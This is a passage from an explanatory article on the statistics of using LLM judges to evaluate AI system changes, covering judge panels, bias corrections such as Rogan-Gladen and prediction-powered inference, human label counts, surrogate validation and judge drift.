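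Adding many more judges barely raises the number of effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges still gave only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kind of task. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinions about as well as 2.3 to 3.7 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset.

Choosing panel members for variety worked better than adding more members. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate but made much the same mistakes as the others. Finding which judges to swap requires human labels.

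These studies measured errors on single items. The correlation between judges' errors in estimating a prompt's effect might be higher or lower. If it were also 0.39, three judges would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 23%, nine by 32%, and an unlimited number by 38%. A panel of three from different companies would probably be enough for the support team. The team should report each judge's effect as well as the average, because disagreement about the direction of the effect is a good reason to collect more human ratings.

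Agreement within the panel is weaker evidence. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. In one example, a panel unanimously chose the wrong answer, but its preference was unusually sensitive to changes such as swapping the order of the answers. They combine such signs into a risk score that helps decide which verdicts people should review. When they accepted only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk, the average error rate fell to about 15%.

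### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging reduces errors that vary at random across whatever the team repeats. New runs reduce the effect of variation in the assistant's behaviour, new items reduce the effect of chance in task selection, and new judge models or wordings reduce the effect of each one's peculiarities. An error common to every item, run, wording and judge stays the same size however much the team repeats, and standard errors calculated from the judges' scores will not include it.

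In the mental-health study by Badawi and colleagues, four judges from three companies scored replies systematically higher than the clinicians did, even though the researchers excluded each judge's scores for models from its own company. Averaging the four judges' scores would not remove any inflation they shared.

The judges in the counselling study described earlier shared an error that also distorts comparisons. All four estimated a lower effect of the structured prompt on overall quality than the experts did, which is a grader-by-condition interaction in the same direction for every judge. Their estimates average −0.20, against the experts' +0.83. Treating the four as a random sample of judges gives a 95% interval of about −0.7 to +0.3, which excludes the experts' estimate. Adding more judges with the same preferences would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

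## Correcting the effect with human labels, and how many are needed

Human ratings can remove an error that all the judges share, which averaging over more judges can't do. People rate a random sample of the outputs that the judge has also scored, called a calibration sample. The team then uses the gaps between the human scores and the judge's to correct the measured effect.

The judge's scores alone can't supply the correction. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if a judge favours longer, more elaborate answers, a team needs a few trusted labels to tell whether those answers are better or the judge is biased, because the judge's comparisons fit both explanations. Across the fifteen judges in the paper's experiments, the bias towards length was strong in cheap models and absent from the most capable ones, so a team has to check its own judge.

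### Undoing the judge's error rates

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. It solves the earlier equation for a judged pass rate to get the human one:

$$\hat\theta_c = \frac{\hat p_c + Sp_c - 1}{Se_c + Sp_c - 1}$$

$\hat p_c$ is the judge's pass rate under condition $c$, and the team estimates sensitivity and specificity from the calibration sample. In Schultzberg's example, the judge passed 58.55% of the old version's outputs with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives 0.5355/0.85 = 63%, which is the human pass rate.

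The 95% interval has to allow for chance in the judge's pass rate and in both error rates:

$$\hat\theta_c \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta_c)^2\dfrac{Sp_c(1-Sp_c)}{m_0} + \hat\theta_c^2\,\dfrac{Se_c(1-Se_c)}{m_1}}}{Se_c+Sp_c-1}$$

The judge has scored $n$ outputs, and the calibration sample contains $m_1$ that people passed and $m_0$ that they failed. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect judgment to each labelled group, add about two passes and two fails to the judge's totals, and shift the centre of the confidence interval slightly. The correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, causes the most trouble. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so every error in the numerator becomes five times as large.

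Lee and colleagues tried the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and a tenth of the votes served as the calibration sample. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to confirm a five-point gain.

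A team might do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when this is true, assuming the judge can score unlimited outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can do better than averaging the same number of human labels. If both are 90%, the correction does better only when the human pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

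Labelling unequal numbers of good and bad outputs can also shorten the interval. But the support team can't set those numbers in advance, because it doesn't know which outputs people will pass until they have rated them. Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict instead would distort the estimated sensitivity and specificity, unless the analysis weights the labels to compensate.

### Subtracting the mean residual

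The difference estimator doesn't need the two error rates. Following the residual identity, the team estimates the difference in mean residuals from labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's effect:

$$\hat\delta = (\bar S_1 - \bar S_0) - (\bar R_1 - \bar R_0)$$

The judge's averages, $\bar S$, come from all outputs, and the mean residuals, $\bar R$, come from a random labelled sample of each condition. If the support team's judge shows a gain of five points and its mean residual is two points higher under the new prompt, the corrected gain is three points.

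This estimator is the basis of prediction-powered inference (PPI), a family of methods that combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. It is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample from each condition. It fails if, for instance, the team labels only conversations that led to complaints or only outputs from the old prompt. If some outputs were more likely to be selected than others, the team has to weight each residual by the inverse of that output's selection probability.

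A bad judge makes the plain estimator noisier than human labels alone. A tuned version, called PPI++, reduces the judge's influence with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_c = \bar H_c + \lambda\,(\bar S_c - \bar S_c^{\text{lab}})$$

$\bar H_c$ is the average human score in the labelled sample, and $\bar S_c^{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's average score on the same outputs. The term in brackets adjusts for a labelled sample that is by chance easier or harder than the rest. A weight of 1 gives the plain estimator, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. When the judge has scored very many outputs, the best weight is the covariance between human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. With enough labels to estimate that weight well, the tuned version is at least as precise as the human labels alone.

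Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that for pass-or-fail scores and large samples, tuned PPI has the smallest variance any such method can achieve, plain PPI has the next smallest, and Rogan-Gladen has the largest. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

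They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for tuned PPI, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate for some combinations of judge and models, but nearly always did for one combination in which the judge's errors happened to cancel.

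But the calibration samples contained only 41 to 49 votes. By a rough calculation, those votes alone would give 90% intervals 23 to 26 points wide. With judges this weak, even the best correction removed the bias but did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Correcting each condition separately

Combining the labels from both prompts to estimate one set of error rates is risky, even though the larger sample gives more precise estimates. The earlier two-judge example shows why, since Judge 2 turned a ten-point gain into a ten-point loss.

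Over all 200 outputs, Judge 2 has a pooled sensitivity of 120/130, or 92.3%, and a pooled specificity of 60/70, or 85.7%. The multiplier is therefore 0.78, and the corrected effect is −10/0.78 = −12.8 points, so the correction increases the error. Sensitivity is 100% and specificity 75% under A, while under B they are 85.7% and 100%. Correcting A and B separately with their own rates recovers the human figures exactly.

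| Correction of Judge 2 | Passes under A | Passes under B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.0% | −10.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled | 71.4% | 58.6% | −12.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 60.0% | 70.0% | +10.0 points |
| Mean residual, pooled | 70.0% | 60.0% | −10.0 points |
| Mean residual, separate | 60.0% | 70.0% | +10.0 points |

The pooled mean residual is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Pooling is safe only if the judge's errors are the same in both conditions, which is what the team is trying to find out. Schultzberg also uses labels from both versions to estimate or limit this kind of bias.

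Other methods divide the outputs more finely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies between kinds of output. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also corrects the group biases it measures, and proves a tighter limit on the remaining bias when the user names the group than when the method infers it from the text. The support team would name the prompt as the group.

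### Calibrating scores and testing each new system

Both corrections use new labels from every condition. Causal Judge Evaluation, or CJE, tries to reuse labels from one system on others. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Label a sample of outputs from a base system and fit a curve that converts each judge score into the expected reference score. The curve can also take the length of the answer into account.
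2. Have the judge score the new system's outputs, convert the scores with the same curve, and average them.
3. Label 50 to 200 of the new system's outputs and test whether the reference score minus the converted score averages zero.
4. If the test finds a difference, fit a new curve for that system or decline to report its average quality.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They compared five systems: Llama 3.3 70B as the base, the same model run again, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and the reference was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score. The benchmark therefore tests whether a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, and doesn't measure whether either agrees with people. Both GPT models come from OpenAI,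 and any mistake they share would leave no residual.

Intervals calculated from the raw judge scores contained the reference value in 0 of 50 trials. A constant offset between the two models' scores would be enough to cause this, and would be harmless in a comparison. The raw scores still put 91% of pairs of systems in the right order, and calibration with answer length raised this to 94%. Reliable intervals also required allowing for error in the fitted curve. With ordinary standard errors, which ignored that error, 95% intervals contained the reference value only 15% to 52% of the time.

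In the tests on new systems, the unhelpful system clearly failed, as GPT-5's scores averaged 0.31 lower than the converted judge scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three systems passed, including the one with a different system prompt, which is closest to the support team's case. In a separate experiment on programming tasks, with unit tests as the reference, GPT-4o-mini's scores for its own code also failed, with an average gap of 0.065.

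A gap of 0.31 is easy to detect. If the judge disagrees with people on about 10% of outputs, a test with 200 labels would miss a five-point bias roughly 40% of the time, and one with 50 labels would miss it 80% of the time. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows how badly a missed failure can distort an estimate, using a real trial of job training with 445 participants. The training's effect on 1978 earnings was $1,794. The analysis used a deliberately useless stand-in for those earnings, which was earnings in 1975, before the training began. When a fifth of the participants had labels, converting 1975 earnings into predicted 1978 earnings, as CJE converts judge scores, lost 92% of the effect. The accompanying test detected the problem in only 15% of random splits. Tuned PPI stayed almost unbiased with the same stand-in because it relied on the labels instead.

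The support team therefore shouldn't let a test decide whether to correct. An effect estimate is a difference between means, so the team needs to correct the means, and adding back the average gap does that. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting a system's quality after a failed test because this correction repairs only the mean. Their own recommended estimator already adds the average gap whenever labels are available, which makes it the difference estimator with converted scores in place of raw ones.

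### Which correction survives a change in the outputs

The choice of correction matters when the labelled outputs differ from those the team wants to measure. Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased if the pass rate changes but the judge's error rates don't. PPI becomes biased in that case, because the mean residual it uses as its correction depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. Chen and colleagues favour PPI for its precision but leave such shifts to future work.

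Landesberg and Narayan tested the claim on 9,999 pairs of answers. They changed the share of positive labels in the calibration sample while the test data stayed at about 51% positive. Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below 0.7 points. CJE's estimate was 14 points too low when the calibration sample had 30% positives, and 14 points too high when it had 70%. When the calibration sample had the same share of positives as the test data, CJE was much more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

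Each side is right under its own assumption, but neither assumption covers the support team's main worry, that the new prompt changes the judge's error rates. Using only labels from the old version, we can apply both corrections to Schultzberg's example, where the true gain is two points.

| Correction | Only the pass rate changes | Sensitivity also falls from 90% to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, old labels | +2.0 points | −0.3 points |
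| Mean residual, old labels | +1.7 points | −0.25 points |
| Either, labels from both versions | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |

For a change of this size, the choice of method makes a difference of 0.3 points, while labelling the new version makes a difference of more than two. The choice of method matters more when a team has artificially balanced its calibration sample, for example with equal numbers of passes and fails. A team with labelled random samples from both prompts can use tuned PPI, the more precise method.

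### How many labels

The number of labels depends on how much the residuals vary. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 10% of outputs under each prompt, half wrong passes and half wrong fails, so the residuals average zero and have a variance of 0.10. With $m$ labelled outputs per condition, all independent, the 95% interval for the difference in mean residuals extends either side by

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{m}+\frac{0.10}{m}} \quad\text{so}\quad m = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.20}{h^2}$$

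For an interval of ±5 points, $m$ is 0.768/0.0025, or about 307 labelled outputs per condition. An interval of ±2 points needs about 1,920, but the support team has only 1,000 outputs for each prompt, and it wouldn't need the judge if people rated all of them.

If people pass around 65% of outputs, the variance of their marks is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and reaching the ±5 interval with human labels alone would take about 700 labels per condition. The comparison changes when the assistant is better and people pass more of its outputs. The table gives the labels needed per condition for ±5 points with the same 10% balanced disagreement, assuming the judge scores enough outputs to make its own sampling error negligible.

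| Method | People pass 65% | People pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 699 | 277 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 449 | 1,124 |
| Difference estimator | 307 | 307 |
| Tuned difference estimator | 274 | 222 |

At a pass rate of 90%, only the tuned difference estimator needs fewer human labels than human labelling without a judge. The plain difference estimator needs more, and Rogan-Gladen needs four times as many.

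The team can use the same labels to test the judge for bias and to correct the measured effect. If it rates 307 outputs per prompt and finds a residual difference of +2 points, it subtracts two points from the effect and includes the ±5-point uncertainty in its final interval, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Showing that no correction is necessary takes more labels. With 307 per prompt, the interval for the residual difference fits inside ±5 points only if the estimated difference is exactly zero. For an 80% chance that it fits when the judge has no bias, the team needs about 840 labels per prompt.

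### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for pass-or-fail marks no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels by a factor of more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones, and people label a random sample. More judge scores can't raise this limit. For the judge in the 65% column, $\rho$ is 0.78 and the limit is 2.6, which is the ratio between 699 and 274.

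Their main result is that the saving in human labels can't exceed a factor of two when the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the pass rate of the system under test. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of tasks and the judge is wrong about 10% of its outputs. The judge's mistakes are then as common as the failures it has to find, so its marks are a poor guide to how many failures there are. If it wrongly passes as many outputs as it wrongly fails, the saving is only a factor of 1.25. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, the limit rises to four.

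High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. When people pass nearly every output, a judge that passes outputs at random can agree with them often, but its verdicts have zero correlation with theirs, so it saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in human labels on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail marks, the savings factor stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks helped a little. Current judges make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, but so do the systems they score, and the result depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the system. Larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing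 it, which may be true of a support reply that has to follow a written refund policy.

### Choosing which runs to label

The label counts so far were calculated as if outputs were independent, but the support team has five runs of each task under each prompt. If the judge scores one run wrongly because of the awkward refund rule, it will probably make the same mistake on most of that task's runs, so labelling all of them would mostly measure that mistake again.

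Write $r_w$ for the correlation between residuals on two runs of the same task under the same prompt, and $r_b$ for the correlation between runs of the same task under different prompts. If people label $k$ runs per prompt for each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the residual difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma_R^2}{nk}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\,r_w - k\,r_b\bigr]$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of a single residual, 0.10 in the example. The middle term is the cost of labelling similar outputs. The last one is the benefit of using the same tasks for both prompts, since a mistake the judge makes under both cancels out.

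With illustrative values of 0.3 for $r_w$ and 0.2 for $r_b$, labelling all five runs of 60 tasks takes 300 labels per prompt and gives an interval of ±5.5 points. Labelling one run of each of the 200 tasks gives the same interval with 200 labels. The team should therefore label one random run of every task under both prompts before labelling a second run of any task.

Labelling two runs per task and prompt would require 800 labels and about 133 hours of rating, compared with about 330 hours for all 2,000 outputs. The interval for the residual difference would be ±4.2 points.

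For each task, the team takes the judge's average under the new prompt minus its average under the old one, then subtracts the corresponding difference in mean residuals. The average of the 200 corrected differences is the effect estimate, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{200}$ is its standard error. The standard error accounts for chance variation in the tasks, runs and labels together. Landesberg and Narayan follow the same principle when they resample whole prompts, with all their answers, to calculate intervals.

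Suppose human ratings vary as the judge's did in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the item effects and 0.3 for the runs. The corrected effect then has a margin of about ±4.8 points, so a corrected gain of five points would have an interval from 0.2 to 9.8. The 800 human labels alone would give a margin of ±5.0. The judge helps so little because its scores would have predicted much of the variation in task difficulty, and giving both prompts the same tasks already removes that variation. A team with paired tasks should run this comparison on a pilot sample before assuming that a judge will halve the number of labels it needs.

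### Fixing a tolerance in advance

The team also has to decide how much judge error it can accept. The three-point margin in the earlier equivalence example depended on a measured gain of five points, which the team can't know before the experiment. It is safer to start from the smallest effect that matters, meaning the smallest true gain for which the team would release the new prompt, and to set the tolerance for judge error at a fraction of that effect.

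Dorner and colleagues show that, with enough data, systems are ranked correctly if the bias in each system's score is less than half the smallest gap between any two systems' true scores. When two prompts are compared, this condition ensures only that the direction of the effect is right, because the biases could be opposite and together cancel nearly all of the gap.

A stricter rule is to require the bias in the measured effect itself to be less than half the smallest gain that matters. Suppose that gain is four points, so the bias must be below two. In a large enough test, a prompt with no effect will then show a gain of less than two points, and a prompt with a true gain of four will show more than two, so the team can tell them apart. If the bias could be three points in either direction, the first prompt could show a gain of three points and the second a gain of only one.

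The label counts follow from the tolerance, again with 10% balanced disagreement and independent outputs.

| Smallest effect that matters | Tolerance (half) | Labels per condition for an interval of ± the tolerance | Labels per condition for an 80% chance of showing that an unbiased judge is within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 307 | 840 |
| 6 points | 3 points | 850 | 2,340 |
| 4 points | 2 points | 1,920 | 5,250 |
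| 2 points | 1 point | 7,680 | 21,000 |

If the team corrects the effect, it can plan from the third column. It needs the fourth only to report the judge's effect uncorrected. The number of labels required is proportional to the disagreement rate, so a judge that disagreed with people on 2% of outputs would require a fifth as many labels as one that disagreed on 10%.

Before anyone sees the scores, the team should write down the smallest effect it wants to detect, the fraction, the correction method and the number of labels. To detect a gain as small as two points, as in the earlier example, the team would need about 1,540 labels per prompt even if the disagreement rate were only 2%. With 1,000 outputs per prompt, it would have to collect more tasks or settle for detecting larger gains.

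## Reusing a validated scorer on new changes, models and versions

Labelling 400 outputs for every new prompt would take the support team about 67 hours per prompt, so the team would like to validate its judge once and then rely on it. One labelled comparison can't justify that, because it shows only how the judge's errors differed between two particular prompts, and the next prompt may change those errors in another way. To skip the labels, the team needs evidence from many similar changes that the effect measured by the judge predicts the effect the team cares about.

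### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. A surrogate is a measure used in place of the outcome one cares about, usually because that outcome is slow to observe. A cancer trial might compare tumour sizes after three months instead of waiting years to compare survival.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome:

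$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $W$ the treatment and $S$ the surrogate, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Suppose the support team's outcome is whether the customer's problem was solved. If 80% of the replies that the judge passes solve the problem under the old prompt, 80% must do so under the new one. The rate among replies that the judge fails must also be the same under both prompts. A new prompt can then change the share of problems solved only by changing the share of replies that pass.

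If the criterion fails, a measure can correlate with the outcome and still give the wrong direction for a change's effect on it. In this invented example, each prompt produces 1,000 replies.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the judge passes | 600 | 700 |
| Problems solved by those replies | 480 (80%) | 490 (70%) |
| Replies the judge fails | 400 | 300 |
| Problems solved by those replies | 120 (30%) | 60 (20%) |
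| Problems solved in total | 600 (60%) | 550 (55%) |

Under both prompts, a passed reply is 50 percentage points more likely to solve the problem than a failed one, and the correlation between the judge's mark and the outcome is about 0.5. With the new prompt, the pass rate rises by ten points, but the share of customers whose problem is solved falls by five points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It could happen if the new prompt made replies more polished, so that more of them passed, but also less accurate. If Prentice's criterion had held, replies under the new prompt would have solved 650 problems.

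To check the criterion, researchers need outcomes from both conditions, but a surrogate is meant to save them from collecting those outcomes. Around 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues developed an alternative that uses many past trials. Each trial provides two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If these pairs lie close to a line, the surrogate effect in a new trial of the same kind predicts the outcome effect. The squared correlation between the true effects measures the strength of this relationship, called trial-level surrogacy.

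### Why one kind of validity doesn't imply the other

Schultzberg applies the idea to AI products by treating each change to a system as a trial, and proves that neither Prentice's criterion nor trial-level surrogacy implies the other. The proof uses two small constructed examples. In one, every change raises the average score by one or two units, and the outcome depends on the treatment only through the score, as Prentice requires, but the slope of that dependence varies from change to change.

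| Effect on the score | Outcome gained per unit of score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a change that raises the score by two units is as likely to do harm as good. This example is extreme because it requires a higher score to accompany a worse outcome in half of the changes. If the slope varied in size but stayed positive, the score would correctly predict the direction of the change in outcome but not its size.

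In the other construction, each change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but the two vary independently within a condition, so once the condition is known, an output's score gives no further information about that output's outcome. High agreement on single outputs is therefore neither sufficient nor, in principle, necessary for trial-level surrogacy.

### Learning the relation from past changes

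A company that has run both judge evaluations and live tests on many past changes can estimate the relation from its records. A live test, or A/B test, gives randomly chosen users the old or the new version and compares what happens. Both effects contain sampling noise, which makes the relation look weaker than it is:

$$r^2_{\text{observed}} = r^2_{\text{true}} \times \frac{V_S}{V_S+N_S} \times \frac{V_Y}{V_Y+N_Y}$$

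$V_S$ and $V_Y$ are the variances of the true effects on the score and the outcome, and $N_S$ and $N_Y$ are the average noise variances. In Schultzberg's running example, $V_S = 4$, $N_S = 1$, and $V_Y = N_Y = 0.09$, so a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

The correction subtracts the noise variances, which the company knows from its standard errors, before calculating the correlation. It assumes the two sets of errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if the judge scores the same conversations that the live test measures. It also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17.

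Schultzberg then turns the relation into a rule for deciding whether to ship a change, reject it or send it to a live test. If the true effects and the noise are normally distributed, a judged gain of $x$ predicts an outcome effect with mean and variance

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{C}{V_S+N_S}(x-\mu_S), \qquad v = V_Y - \frac{C^2}{V_S+N_S}$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average effects of past changes and $C$ is the covariance of the true effects. The company ships the change if the probability of no benefit is at most 10%, which means $m(x)$ must be at least $1.28\sqrt{v}$. It rejects the change if the probability of a benefit is at most 10%, and otherwise runs a live test.

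In the running example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. Under the rule, a change ships if its judged gain is above 2.94 points and is rejected if it is below −3.02. Only about 20% of changes meet either condition, even with a squared correlation of 0.6, and the other 80% still need a live test. A noisier evaluation raises the threshold for shipping. With the support team's standard error of 1.9 points, it would be about 4.9 points, so a five-point gain would barely pass.

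The company also has to estimate these quantities, and a poor estimate can make the rule too permissive. When Schultzberg simulated a rule with a 5% limit on harmful or useless releases, 20% of companies with 100 past changes exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400.

The support team could use the same subtraction with human ratings as its outcome. Suppose it has labelled one run per task for 20 past prompt changes, 8,000 labels in all. Each difference in mean residuals has a standard error of 2.8 points, as calculated earlier. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, their variance is 11.56, of which noise accounts for 7.84. The remaining 3.72 implies that the judge's error varies from change to change with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

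For the 21st change, the team could skip the labels, subtract the average past difference and widen the margin of error to allow for variation in that difference. The standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 points, and a corrected gain of five points would have an interval from about −0.3 to 10.3. Even this is optimistic, because 20 changes are too few to estimate the variation precisely. The estimate is also 1.9 points, but the true value could be anywhere from zero to over three. Past validation can replace new labels when the judge's errors have varied little over many similar changes and the new effect is large in comparison.

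### Which changes count as similar

The calculation works only if the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg shows that pooling different kinds of change can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose prompt edits have small effects on both the score and the outcome, model replacements have large effects on both, and the score does not predict the outcome within either group. The pooled data will still show a strong relation, because the two groups form separate clusters. In one constructed case, the squared correlation is zero in each group and 0.81 overall.

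The five acne effects have this problem on a small scale, since they come from two products. A company's records can also be misleading if they contain only changes that passed an earlier check. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this filtering made a true squared correlation of 0.6 look like 1.

The bank Nubank has published unusually favourable evidence that illustrates both problems. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares judged failure rates with customer satisfaction, scored by whether customers would recommend the service, for ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The two versions with the largest improvements cut judged failures by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by 37, while a version that barely improved on judged failures had almost no effect on customers.

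Gupta and colleagues measured all ten versions against the same basic agent, which could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could also look up deliveries and reissue cards. The correlation shows that the judge can detect large improvements like these, but not that it could distinguish between two wordings of the same prompt. The company had also used the judge's scores to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers.

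The relation looks different for Nubank's other agents. For debt management, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points but satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of judged failure fell by 11 and 15 points and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Each agent had its own judging criteria, so if the company had applied the relation from card deliveries, it would have misjudged the size of these gains.

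### Headlines that inform and headlines that attract clicks

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of experiments in which a news site showed visitors different headlines for the same article. The analysis used 183 headline changes from 183 experiments. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

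Real differences accounted for 93% of the variance in judged effects and 74% of the variance in click effects, so noise was not the main difficulty. After correction for noise, the squared correlation between the two effects was still only 0.023. The rule would have required a judged gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale before shipping a headline, so every change went to a live test. None of the ten types of change showed a clear relation between judged and click effects, though each type had at most 27 changes.

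The judge had rated how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. A vague headline can attract more clicks because it withholds something, so the result is weak evidence of whether the judge rated clarity well. Even if a judge reproduces human ratings of clarity perfectly, its scores can be almost useless for predicting clicks, so validation against human ratings doesn't show that a judge can predict what users do.

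Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used the same archive but asked GPT-4o-mini to predict the click rate, so the model was used in place of the users rather than a rater. They selected 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real visitors, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions gave a drop of 0.045 percentage points, or 39% of the human effect.

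Persson and colleagues then converted the predictions into expected click rates with a curve fitted to human data. The two most flexible curves gave drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points. They conclude that this closes the gap because the remaining difference isn't statistically significant, but the estimates are only 68% and 62% of the human effect. The estimates also concern the average effect of one kind of change, which is easier to predict than the separate effects of 183 different changes.

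Their framework states two conditions under which such a conversion gives the right effect:

- Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the model's output. Given that output and the known background facts, the treatment must carry no further information about the human outcome.
- Comparability, which means that the relation between the model's output and the human outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the data used to fit the curve.

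Old data can show that surrogacy failed in the past, but can't establish either condition for a new treatment. Persson and colleagues point out that the method can pass their residual test on past treatments and still fail on the next one, if the new treatment affects people in a way the model's output doesn't reflect. Their simulation shows this less clearly than their argument does, because the estimate for the old treatments was also off, by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30. They recommend a small human pilot, and a larger one when the treatment is more novel or a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

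### New judge versions and new systems

A new version of the judge, or new instructions for the same version, can break a relation between scores and outcomes that took years to establish. When Gupta and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite their judge's instructions, its accuracy on one criterion rose from 58% to 73%. Mixing scores from both sets of instructions in one comparison would have made the judge's improvement look like a change in the agent.

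Mixing judge versions does less damage if each comparison uses a single version and only the record of past comparisons mixes them. Suppose the judge multiplies true effects by a factor that averages 0.85 and varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the changes under test. By Schultzberg's formula, the squared correlation would fall from 0.6 to about 0.57. A version that shrinks the effects of some kinds of change more than others could do more harm, and make the relation look either weaker or stronger.

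A scorer can also become less accurate when the systems under test change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers from the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics, judges trained on answers from weaker models were less accurate on answers from stronger ones, in every combination of judge and training method. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, so part of the loss came from outdated training data. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

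The retrained judges did nearly as well on the older answers as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better. Most judges were also less accurate on questions they had not been trained on. The judges were fairly small models with specialised training. A large general model with written instructions might lose accuracy more slowly as new systems appear, but its instructions and examples are still usually based on the mistakes of earlier systems.

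A scorer can distort a comparison between model families even when every rating is recent. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three blinded raters scored work that participants produced with GPT or Claude models. They gave the GPT submissions 3.52 on average and the Claude submissions 3.40. The judge gave them 3.85 and 3.56, which more than doubled the difference, from 0.12 to 0.29. A team that had validated this judge on prompts for only one family would not have seen the problem until it switched to the other.

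### Optimising against the judge

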